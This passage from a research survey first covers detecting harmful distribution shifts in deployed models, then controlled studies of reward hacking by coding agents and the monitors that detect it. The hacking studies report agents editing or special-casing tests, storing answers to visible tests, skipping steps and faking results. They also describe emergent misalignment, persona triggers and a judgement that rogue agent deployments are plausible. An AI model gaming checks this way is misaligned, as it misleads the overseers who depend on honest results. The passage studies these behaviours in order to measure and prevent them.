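Under label shift, the lender could infer the new default rate from how common short credit histories had become. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, showed that any classifier's predictions can take the place of credit history, so long as the engineer knows its error rates from old labelled data. With π for the new prevalence:

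share predicted positive = recall × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π)

Suppose a diagnostic model has a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1, and flags 24% of this month's patients. If π is the share of patients who have the disease, then 0.24 = 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π), so π = 0.14 / 0.7 = 20%. The 24% overestimates π because some of the flagged patients are healthy.

With more than two classes, the same calculation uses a matrix. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) writes it as w = C⁻¹μ. Each entry of the confusion matrix C is the share of old cases with a given predicted and true class, and μ lists the share of new cases predicted to be in each class. The result, w, lists each class's new frequency divided by its old one. If the share of patients with the disease rises from 10% to 20%, w is 2 for the sick and 0.89 for the healthy.

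These weights can also correct individual predictions. The odds of disease should rise by a factor of 2 / 0.89 = 2.25, so a patient whom the model gave a 30% chance of disease has about a 49% chance. The weights can be estimated even if the original model is biased or badly calibrated, provided that C has an inverse. With two classes, recall and the false-positive rate must differ, and in practice they must differ by a good margin. An error of one percentage point in the share of predicted positives becomes an error of 1.4 points in prevalence when the rates are 0.8 and 0.1, but 10 points when they are 0.3 and 0.2. Instead of inverting the matrix, one can penalise weights far from 1, which limits this amplification of errors, or fit the weights by maximum likelihood.

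All of this requires P(X|Y) to stay the same, and a new variant with milder symptoms would change it. If the variant reduced recall to 0.6, a prevalence of 28% would produce the same 24% of predicted positives, so the engineer would still calculate a prevalence of 20% and could not detect the mistake from the share of positives.

### Checking continuously

Most statistical tests limit the probability of a false alarm for a single check at a sample size fixed in advance. An engineer who runs an independent 5% test every week has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year, even if nothing changes.

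Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that allows constant checking. It needs at least some true labels, which may arrive late, and it tests for a rise in error instead of a change in inputs. The engineer first uses old labelled data to calculate an upper bound U on the model's original error. Each new label then updates a lower bound Lₜ on the average error since deployment. The alarm sounds when

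Lₜ > U + ε

where ε is the increase that the operator will tolerate. Lₜ comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with a stated probability, however often someone looks. If U fails with probability at most 2.5% and the sequence with probability at most 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This holds for any kind of shift, including concept drift, because the test measures errors directly.

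This method needs many labels. Suppose the lender whose model's error rose from 12% to 15.5% had 10,000 old labelled cases and tolerates one extra percentage point of error. With Hoeffding's inequality, a simple bound that makes no assumption about the distribution, U is about 13.4% and the alarm level about 14.4%. Even for one planned check, the lender would need roughly 14,000 new labels before the lower bound reached that level. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend tighter bounds that account for the variance and detect harmful shifts sooner.

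Averaging over the whole period since deployment can also delay the alarm. If a model runs at 12% error for 10,000 cases and then jumps to 20%, the average doesn't pass 14.4% for another 4,300 cases, even with perfect measurement. Starting a fresh test at every time point avoids this delay, but the guarantee then covers the average time until a false alarm, not the chance that one ever occurs.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapted the test for cases where no new labels are available. They train a second model to estimate the first one's error on each input. Using old labelled data, they choose a cutoff for the estimates that catches as many high-error cases as possible while keeping the share of wrong flags below a limit, such as 20%. After deployment, they track the share of inputs whose estimated error is above the cutoff,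 again with a confidence sequence. In the lender example, an estimator that had learned to flag the third income bin would flag 20% of applicants before either shift, 30% after the harmful one and still 20% after the harmless one.

An estimator of a model's error doesn't have to be very accurate to catch many high-error cases. Amoukou and colleagues trained models on four datasets, including house prices and home-equity loans, after removing most of the examples from one subgroup, then gradually put those examples back to simulate a shift. The estimators explained less than 30% of the variation in error but caught between 40% and 90% of high-error cases. The share of flags that were wrong nearly always stayed under 25% after the shift, though it sometimes reached 40%.

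The false-alarm guarantee holds only if flagged cases with low error do not become more common than they were in the old data. An increase in applicants whom the estimator flags but for whom the model predicts accurately would violate this condition. Like other checks that use only inputs, the method can also miss concept drift.

Another approach, weighted conformal test martingales, adapts to mild covariate shift and reserves alarms for worse changes. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), it also diagnoses whether an alarm comes from concept drift or extreme covariate shift. The martingale is like the money of a gambler who bets against the hypothesis of no change. If nothing has changed, the game is fair, and a gambler who starts with 1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the monitor can sound the alarm at 20.

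### D3M: disagreement between plausible models

Many models can fit the same training data about equally well. They tend to agree on familiar inputs, where the training data closely constrain their predictions, and to disagree on unfamiliar ones. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) presents Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), which uses that disagreement as a warning.

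During training, the engineer gives a neural network a Bayesian last layer. For each input, this layer produces a probability distribution over the class scores instead of one fixed set of scores. The average prediction serves as the deployed model, and random draws from the distribution represent alternative models.

Calibration uses old data that played no part in training. D3M takes a batch of m inputs, draws 5,000 sets of alternative predictions, and calculates how often each set differs from the deployed model's predictions:

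disagreement(k) = (number of inputs on which set k differs) / m

It keeps the largest of the 5,000 values and repeats this on 1,000 batches to learn how large that maximum normally gets. After deployment, it computes the same maximum for each new batch and raises an alarm if the result falls in the top α of the 1,000 calibration maxima. For example, suppose each batch has 50 inputs, α is 10%, and only one old batch in ten had a maximum of 26% or more. A new batch on which some set differs for 14 inputs, or 28%, would trigger an alarm.

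Detectron, an earlier method based on disagreement, trains new models to disagree with the deployed one on each incoming batch while still agreeing on the training data. D3M needs neither the training data nor further training after deployment, which matters to a hospital that can't keep patient records on the device running the model. However, its alternative models are less varied, because only the last layer changes. To compensate, Nguyen and colleagues draw each predicted class at random from the model's probabilities instead of taking the most likely one, which adds noise.

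#### What the guarantees cover

The theorems concern an idealised version of D3M that searches all sufficiently accurate models for the one that disagrees most. They assume two classes and a fixed correct answer for each input, so they cover changes in the inputs but not concept drift. If disagreement doesn't increase, the false-positive rate is at most α plus a term that shrinks exponentially with the amount of training data.

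Detection depends on ε_p and ε_q, the greatest possible disagreement on old and new inputs. If ε_q is larger, D3M detects the shift with high probability given enough inputs, and the number needed grows with

1 / (ξ − 2ε_f)²

where ξ is the largest increase in disagreement for any single alternative model and ε_f is the deployed model's original error. Halving the difference between ξ and 2ε_f quadruples the number of inputs needed, so an accurate model is easier to monitor. If ε_q isn't larger than ε_p, the detection rate is only of the order of α, and collecting more inputs doesn't help.

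The proof that disagreement implies harm has a gap. A lemma in the June 2025 version treats the two as equivalent when disagreement rises by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is a small error allowance and κ limits the total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any set of inputs. But the inputs on which two models disagree are one such set, so disagreement can't rise by more than κ, and no real shift can meet the condition. The theorems therefore support D3M as a detector of rising disagreement, and the evidence that rising disagreement tracks rising error comes from the experiments.

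#### Benchmark and hospital results

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy: heart-disease patients from new hospitals, newly collected CIFAR-style photographs (CIFAR-10.1), and tissue images from a new hospital (Camelyon17). The table gives the share of shifted batches of 50 that each method flagged, at a nominal false-positive rate of 10%.

| Method | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
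|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| Disagreement-free ensemble (change in uncertainty) | 64% | 68% | 82% |
| Classifier two-sample test | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Test on the model's outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 66% | 4% | 89% |
| H-divergence, another comparison of distributions | 37% | 4% | 23% |

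Detectron did better on two of the three benchmarks, so D3M's main advantage is that it is easier to run. D3M's heart-disease result also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs, and with batches of 20 D3M flagged only 25%. With batches of 200 it flagged at least 99% on every benchmark.

These figures probably overstate how well D3M would work in deployment. The researchers searched for settings that gave high detection rates and few false alarms, and counted only runs whose false-positive rate on old data was below 10%. A hospital could also check false positives on old data before deployment, but it couldn't tune the monitor on a future shift.

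The hospital data covered more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals, and the model predicted death within 14 days from about 900 features. A model trained on patients admitted before the second half of 2017 lost little or no accuracy on those admitted from 2018 to 2021. D3M rarely raised an alarm over that period, while the other methods had more false alarms. To create a harmful shift, the researchers trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52, then mixed in patients over 85. Accuracy fell and every method detected the change. This is a weak comparison of the methods because the two age groups differ so much. Only 0.8% of the younger patients died, compared with 7.8% of the oldest. The experiments also used old records, so no clinician acted on an alarm.

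### CALD and the problem of harmless shifts

A 2026 successor by D3M's first author monitors tabular foundation models, which learn a new task from labelled examples supplied with each request, without retraining. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, call it Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement (CALD). It briefly retrains the model's output layers towards two goals, to stay correct on a small labelled "anchor" set of old cases and to contradict the model's own predictions on the new batch:

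loss = error on the anchor set + β × agreement with the original predictions on the new batch

When the new batch resembles the old data, the two goals conflict and the anchor error stays high. The model can achieve both if the batch differs, so CALD raises an alarm when the anchor error is unusually low compared with the values from K batches of old data. Its false-positive rate is at most α + 1/(K + 1), or about 7% for α = 5% and K = 50.

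The experiment is especially useful because it scores harmless shifts separately. It covered 14 datasets, and a shift counted as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. Averaging the reported rates over the seven harmful and seven harmless shifts gives:

| Method | Harmful shifts flagged | Harmless shifts left alone |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
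| Highest predicted probability | 95% | 45% |
| GradOrth, based on the model's gradients | 76% | 64% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 65% | 61% |
| MMD | 94% | 17% |

TabICL and TabPFN are foundation models. MMD detects nearly every harmful shift because it raises an alarm for nearly every shift. CALD with TabICL best combines detecting harmful shifts with ignoring harmless ones, but its lead over the simplest score comes entirely from one dataset, Adult Income, where accuracy improved by 9.4 points after the shift. CALD never raised an alarm there, while the simplest score always did. On the other six harmless shifts, CALD raised no alarm in 50% of cases and the simplest score in 52%.

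Nguyen and colleagues also used known shifted data to choose CALD's learning rate for each dataset in the main results, so the false-positive guarantee doesn't apply to those results. They report similar average detection with a fixed rate. The theorem that anchor error falls under a shift applies only to extreme shifts, and its condition failed on all ten datasets where they estimated it. They explain that harmless alarms persist because CALD responds to inputs moving anywhere, while accuracy changes only when inputs move into or out of the region where the model makes mistakes, as with the third income bin.

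*DriftGuard* (2026), a system for moderating toxic comments, is meant to raise more targeted alarms by combining overall drift with signals from the kinds of content where a mistake would do the most harm.

### Testing on held-out domains

Engineers can look for harmful shifts before deployment if they have data from several hospitals, regions or years. A held-domain test keeps all the data from at least one hospital out of training, then tests the model on that hospital to see how it handles a new one. A random split can't show this because it puts cases from every hospital in both the training and test data.

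WILDS, a collection of such tests released in 2021, helped make this standard. In its Camelyon17 task, a model trains on small images of lymph-node tissue from three hospitals and must detect cancer in images from another hospital, where staining and scanning differ. Wild-Time, released in 2022, splits data by date instead.

The more recent collection of 14 datasets used to test CALD covers images, text and tables. Foundation models convert the images and text to numerical features, so the same monitor can run on every dataset. Accuracy losses vary so much across the datasets that knowing a shift has occurred reveals little about how harmful it is. Accuracy falls by 1.5 percentage points on Amazon reviews, 8.9 on the Camelyon17 hospital, 15.6 on the heart-disease hospitals, and 27.9 on PACS, which tests object recognition across visual styles such as photographs and sketches.

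A held-domain test with thousands of images may still cover only one new hospital. It can show that a model fails to transfer, but good results at one hospital are weak evidence about the next. The choice of domain also affects the result. In D3M's hospital data, the mortality model would have looked robust if the data had been split by date, but it lost much of its accuracy when they were split by age. A team that uses the held-out hospital to choose between models needs another one for the final test.

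### Responding to an alarm

Before changing the model, an engineer should find out whether the population or the data pipeline has changed. If a software update starts recording monthly income as annual income, applicants will appear much poorer, and the engineer should repair the field. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reproduces both kinds of change on old labelled data to estimate the model's current performance and how much a repair would recover. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved both estimates.

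Reweighting is the easiest change to make to the model itself, because it reuses old labels. In the lender's harmful shift, old cases in the three bins get weights of 0.8, 1 and 1.5, and 10,000 old records are about as informative as 9,300 equally weighted ones. But if a group grew from 1% of old applicants to half of new ones, its members would get a weight of 50, and the 10,000 records would be only about as informative as 400. Lipton and colleagues found that, under label shift, correcting a classifier with the estimated class frequencies improved its predictions.

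Abstention means passing doubtful cases to a person. If the lender sends every applicant in the third bin to a loan officer, the model's error on the remaining cases is 5% both before and after the shift. But the officers' workload rises by half, from 20% of applicants to 30%, when the organisation may be busiest. Real selectors are less accurate than in this example. The error estimators in Amoukou and colleagues' experiments would have referred 40% to 90% of the high-error cases, and usually up to a quarter of referrals would have been unnecessary.

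Retraining can handle changes that reweighting can't, including concept drift, but it requires new labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) treats an alarm as grounds to stop deployment and begin retraining or fine-tuning. Other methods try to make the model cope with the shift without labels from the new population. Nguyen and colleagues tested one such method on their 14 datasets, using a version of TabPFN trained by its developers on simulated data that change over time. Its accuracy on shifted data averaged 1.4 percentage points lower than the standard model's, and 2.2 points lower on the harmful shifts. Every harmful shift remained harmful, and three became worse. An organisation that lets an alarm trigger adaptation automatically therefore needs to test the adapted model before relying on it.

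Rollback restores an earlier version of the model or pipeline. It can help when the problem began with an update, but if the population has changed, the earlier version will face the same new population with older training data. The D3M experiments measured only detection, so they don't show whether a hospital should respond to an alarm with retraining, rollback or a deeper audit. The hospital could investigate this with a shadow deployment, in which the candidate model runs alongside the current one, without affecting decisions, until enough labels arrive to compare them.

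## Controlled tests that reveal reward hacking

A high score looks the same whether a system earned it or hacked it, so testers need another way to judge what the system did. Researchers can keep a better measure hidden from the system, set tasks that it can't pass honestly, leave loopholes open and record which ones it uses, or read the runs that scored well. Hacking rates in these tests range from 0% to more than 90%, largely because researchers count different things and give the systems different instructions.

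### Proxy and gold rewards

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far one can optimise a learned reward before the answers get worse. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models to predict which of two answers the gold model scored higher, then optimised a language model against a proxy and recorded the scores from both reward models.

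They used reinforcement learning and a simpler method, best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which describes how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. With d for the square root of that divergence, the gold score R followed these curves:

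best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much the answers improve at first, and β how strongly further optimisation reduces that improvement. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d is 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 147 answers. Picking the best of about 22,000 raises d to 3 and lowers the gold score to 0.75, even though the proxy score is higher.

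Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions fitted well when tested up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

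The usual penalty for moving away from the original model worked like stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later researchers found the same rise and fall in training methods that have no separate reward model. The exact curve may not hold for human raters, who are less consistent than a gold model that always selects the answer it scores higher. The proxy score keeps rising past the peak, so deciding when to stop requires a fresh measure of quality, such as a small set of new human ratings.

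### Hidden tests for large programs

Coding agents can write more code than their users have time to review, so a suite of automated tests may be the only check on their work. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how much such a suite overstates quality. Their 30 tasks range from a data-format parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification and visible tests of individual features. Hidden tests then combine those features, as a user would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test might do both in one query. The measure is

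gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The researchers tested OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source tool OpenCode with several other models. Nearly all of them scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. For Claude Code, the gap between visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on the search strategy. Large gaps were more common on large programs. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, although the fit was loose (R² = 0.21).

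In the most extreme example, Codex had to write a compiler and instead produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests. It passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure, AIDE, dropped it because the table had a higher visible score. (Three of SpecBench's four authors also helped to create AIDE.)

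Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. One agent's database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues say this agent wasn't deliberately hacking, but its failures widen the gap between visible and hidden pass rates just as a deliberate exploit would.

SpecBench also tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. Claude had developed it against the GCC torture suite, a large set of C programs that also supplied about half of SpecBench's hidden compiler tests. The compiler still had a gap of 14.5 points, almost entirely because it accepted invalid programs. Its original test suite had never checked that it rejected them. A program that doesn't work at all can have a gap of zero, because it fails both sets of tests. The gap is therefore a good measure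 of how far to trust a visible score, but not of how often agents cheat.

### Tasks with no honest solution

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes the ambiguity by making honest success impossible. It alters tests in two existing sets of coding problems so that the tests contradict the written specification. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong answer. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require different answers for the same input. The agent is told to follow the specification, leave the tests alone and stop if it finds a faulty one, so any pass counts as a hack.

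Of the tasks, 349 were based on SWE-bench, which uses bugs from real software projects, and 103 on LiveCodeBench, which uses short programming puzzles. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including code that detected a particular test, changed what counted as "equal", or returned a different answer the second time a test called it with the same input.

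Because the researchers knew that every passing run had cheated, they could measure the recall of model judges directly. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 caught 86% to 89% of hacks on the puzzles. On the SWE-bench tasks, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. Some agents gave a plausible excuse, such as keeping the program compatible with older code, and the judge accepted it. The false-positive rate was harder to measure. The researchers read some of the runs that the judges flagged on the original, solvable tasks and found that most really had cheated.

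GPT-5's 76% cheating rate here doesn't mean it would cheat on 76% of ordinary tasks, because most ordinary tasks have an honest solution. An agent may also follow a contradictory test because it takes the test as evidence of what the user really wants. This still violates the instructions, but it is less worrying than trying to deceive.

### Leaving loopholes open

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) used mostly solvable problems and made cheating easy. They put 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems in folders where the agent could read and edit the tests, and withheld up to 30% of the test cases. Nine problems were ambiguous because the tests rejected some correct answers or a test was wrong. The researchers counted hard-coded answers and most edits to the tests as reward hacking. They put partial solutions, such as a program that handles small inputs properly and guesses the rest,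 in a separate "heuristic" category.

| | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks on 145 clear problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Heuristic solutions on clear problems | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Hacks on 9 ambiguous problems | 44% | 33% | 22% |

Claude Code looks slightly or very untrustworthy depending on how one counts heuristic solutions. The figures for ambiguous problems are imprecise because there were only nine, but they suggest that faulty tests encourage hacking even when nobody designed them to.

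Held-out tests were mediocre at detecting hacks. Across the three agents, 14 submissions passed the visible tests but failed a withheld one. Seven were hacks, three were heuristic solutions, and four were legitimate programs that were too slow or missed an unusual case. The check missed other hacks because they also failed the visible tests. GPT-5 did better as a judge. Among 308 submissions, including 12 confirmed hacks, it missed two hacks and wrongly flagged three other submissions. Only one of those five errors was on a clear problem. However, people reviewed only submissions that an automated check had flagged, plus a few spot checks, so these figures probably leave out any hack that every detector missed.

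*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on longer jobs, such as processing data or tracing a fault through server logs. Thaman says he copied weaknesses common in public benchmarks, such as keeping scoring files where the agent can read them, rather than planting loopholes. A rule-based program checked each run's logs for six kinds of exploit, and a separate grader checked whether the answer was correct, so a run could be both correct and a hack.

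Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had a hacking rate of 0%, GPT-4o 0.9%, o3 11.8% and DeepSeek-R1-Zero 13.9%. The most common exploit was skipping required steps or inventing their results, at 31%, followed by using leaked information, at 24%. Agents hacked more in longer chains of tasks, with a sharp rise at the fifth step, where the grader first uses hidden data and an agent therefore can't confirm for itself that its work is good enough.

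Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found three false alarms. He found no hacks among 50 unflagged runs, but up to about 6% of unflagged runs could still be hacks, which is higher than many of the rates he reports. The paper also gives nonzero rates as low as 0.3% for a single six-step family of tasks, which seems too low for the number of steps tested. Each model attempted 10 instances of each family, so one hack among those 60 steps would be 1.7%, or about 1.1% if all 35 longer chains also counted. The large differences between models are more credible than these small figures.

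### Auditing successful runs

An evaluator can also look for hacks in tests designed for another purpose. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes cheating that METR found while measuring how well models could develop software and do AI research. Some models changed the tests or scoring code, and others found an existing answer that the scorer used for comparison. METR had tried to make the tasks hard to cheat on and had tested the instructions on people and agents. When asked, the models disavowed such strategies, so not knowing what users wanted doesn't explain the cheating.

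According to Gabor and colleagues, METR found hacks in 18 of 789 GPT-5 runs, or 2.3%. Its model judge missed 16.7% of hacks and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs. At those rates, it would catch 15 hacks and raise about 35 false alarms, so around 30% of its flags would be correct. An auditor who counted every flag as a hack would therefore report almost three times the true rate. Hacks were harder to detect in TRACE, a 2026 collection of 517 runs covering 54 kinds of hack. Zhao and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of the hacks in that collection.

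Even a few hacks can distort an evaluation if they occur on the hardest tasks. For instance, METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon grew more than twentyfold when cheating counted as success.

For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR has since examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge. This is a judgement about what is plausible, not a measured rate of cheating.

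### Whether abler models hack more

Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Zhao and colleagues found larger gaps in weaker models. Gabor and colleagues, whose May 2026 revision includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, saw no clear trend over time across developers and a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. These results are compatible, because a model's measured hacking rate depends on more than its willingness to hack. If a model hacks only when it can't find an honest solution, then

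rate of successful hacks = share of tasks it can't solve × share of those on which it tries a hack × share of its hacks that work

The table applies this to two imaginary models.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Solves a task honestly | 40% | 90% |
| Tries a hack when it can't | 10% | 20% |
| The hack works | 50% | 100% |
| Successful hacks on ordinary tasks | 3% | 2% |
| Successful hacks on impossible tasks | 5% | 20% |

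When stuck, the stronger model is twice as likely to try a hack and more likely to succeed, but it looks safer on ordinary tasks because it seldom gets stuck. On impossible tasks, its measured hacking rate is four times the weaker model's. EvilGenie also counts failed hacks, which would raise the weaker model's rate on ordinary tasks to 6%. In SpecBench, honest mistakes on the hidden tests widen the gap, and weaker models make more of them.

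The formula also helps explain why studies disagree about the effect of task difficulty. All 13 of Thaman's models hacked more when he made the honest work harder and left the shortcuts unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, went from 0% to 1.8%, though that increase is too small to be reliable by itself. In ImpossibleBench, by contrast, models cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier. Those tasks have no honest route, so greater difficulty can't make it less attractive, but it may make the code harder for an agent to understand well enough to cheat.

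A model's training, as well as its ability, seems to affect how often it hacks. In Thaman's tests, o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 both completed about 88% of tasks, but o3 hacked in 11.8% of cases and Opus 4.5 in none. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a base model and had similar success rates of 78% and 81%, but V3 hacked in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero mainly with reinforcement learning, but the two models' later training differed in other ways too, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

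Gabor and colleagues also raise the possibility that more capable models hack less on a fixed set of problems only because they can now solve them, and may still hack on harder ones. A benchmark therefore needs new tasks that current models often fail. Otherwise, a falling hacking rate will be weak evidence that models are less willing to hack.

### Making environments harder to exploit

Thaman compared his original environment with a hardened one, which restricted file access, protected the scoring code, checked each step and varied the intermediate results. The hacking rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success hardly changed (83.2% and 82.8%). No single measure worked as well as the combination; protecting the scoring code reduced hacking by 41.5%, and restricting file access reduced it by 36.9%. When Thaman removed the folder that an o3 agent had copied its answer from, the agent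 solved the same task without hacking.

This is good evidence that ordinary security measures make scores more trustworthy. It doesn't show that the models became less prone to hack, and the rule-based detector could have missed new exploits in the hardened environment. Thaman expects the benefit to shrink as models find subtler exploits, unless evaluators keep improving the defences.

In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero but lowered performance on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped agents from changing them, but agents could still write code tailored to the tests. Read-only access helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which had mainly cheated by editing tests.

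Zhao and colleagues made SpecBench's visible tests more thorough by adding ones that combined features, with mixed results. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points on one database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task. The extra tests seem to help when the agent can do the work but lacks feedback, and they may widen the gap when the work is too difficult. Giving agents more time to search didn't reliably close the gap either.

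Asking an agent to review its own work is also unreliable. In an earlier study of code optimisation, the same researchers counted a hack whenever a program improved on the visible measure but not in realistic use. When the agent reviewed its progress after each improvement, the hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on graphics-processor code but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on algorithm problems.

### Instructions and permission to stop

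The wording of a prompt can greatly change how often a model cheats. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases when the prompt told it to pass all the tests without modifying them, but in only 1% when the prompt told it to stop and explain any faulty test. The same change lowered o3's rate from more than 85% to 33%. On the more realistic SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

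Telling a model not to cheat doesn't always stop it. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* compared five OpenAI and Anthropic models on tests adapted from a METR task and several scenarios from Palisade Research, another group that tests AI models. o3 hacked by far the most, often despite instructions not to. A single model judge with one prompt scored the runs, so the ranking is only suggestive.

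Giving the agent an acceptable way to fail worked better for some models. Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by asking for human help. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss of performance on the original tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Developers should therefore test this option on the model they plan to use and have someone available to answer the requests.

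### Inoculation prompting

A developer can also try to change what a model learns from hacks during training. One option is to penalise hacks that a monitor flags, but this may teach the model to hide them. Another is inoculation prompting, which adds a training instruction that makes the behaviour acceptable, such as a statement that reward hacking is allowed on this task. The model should then be less likely to learn to misbehave in general. The developer removes the instruction before deployment.

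The aim is to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. Thaman reports that in a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, a model that learned to reward hack on coding tasks also showed sabotage-like behaviour and pretended to be aligned in some evaluations. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that inoculation prompting substantially reduced the wider misbehaviour.

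Dubiński and colleagues then tested whether inoculation removes the problem or ties it to particular cues. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with a system prompt telling it to give obviously incorrect answers to trivia and behave well otherwise. When they asked it unrelated questions with the same system prompt, 21.6% of its answers were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself, a setup closer to reinforcement learning.

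Other prompts can also act as triggers. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on data that can make it identify as Hitler when a question uses a certain format. Without inoculation, it did so in 31% of answers to a question about its name. Training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced the rate to almost zero in most runs. Restoring the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%, and an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the behaviour back in many cases. A different inoculation prompt had much narrower triggers, so the effect depends on the prompt's wording.

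These experiments used supervised fine-tuning on lies, insecure code and personas, and didn't train models to reward hack. They show one way inoculation can fail, but not how often it does in commercial training. Using the model's own answers reduced the problem for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 but not for Qwen3-32B. Adding written reasoning to the training data also reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Dubiński and colleagues still think inoculation may be worthwhile, because it often removes misbehaviour in ordinary use.

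Testers need to include cues from the training data, even harmless-looking ones, because standard questions can miss the problem. In a related experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but 0.41% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked for a code-like format. At that rate, a tester would need about 730 answers in that format for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer.

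## Experiments on monitors that read actions, reasoning and activations

Researchers can count hacks in those experiments because they have hidden tests or known loopholes. Operators whose agents do ordinary work rarely have either, so their monitors must detect hacks from the record each agent leaves. A monitor's accuracy depends heavily on how much of that record it reads.

### What a monitor can read

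Suppose a coding agent must make some failing tests pass, and instead changes a shared library so that every check succeeds. A monitor of final outputs reads only the agent's closing message and the code it hands in. This monitor is usually a model judge, so building it means writing a prompt, and running it takes one extra model call per task. It will miss the hack if the agent doesn't hand in the altered library.

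A monitor that reads actions also reads the tool calls, including the edit to the library. This gives the judge more text to process, and the edit may still look like a sincere repair. The chain of thought can show that it isn't one if the agent wrote that a real fix would be hard and that it could get round the tests instead. But including the chain of thought adds still more text, and the judge can't use reasoning that the agent never wrote down.

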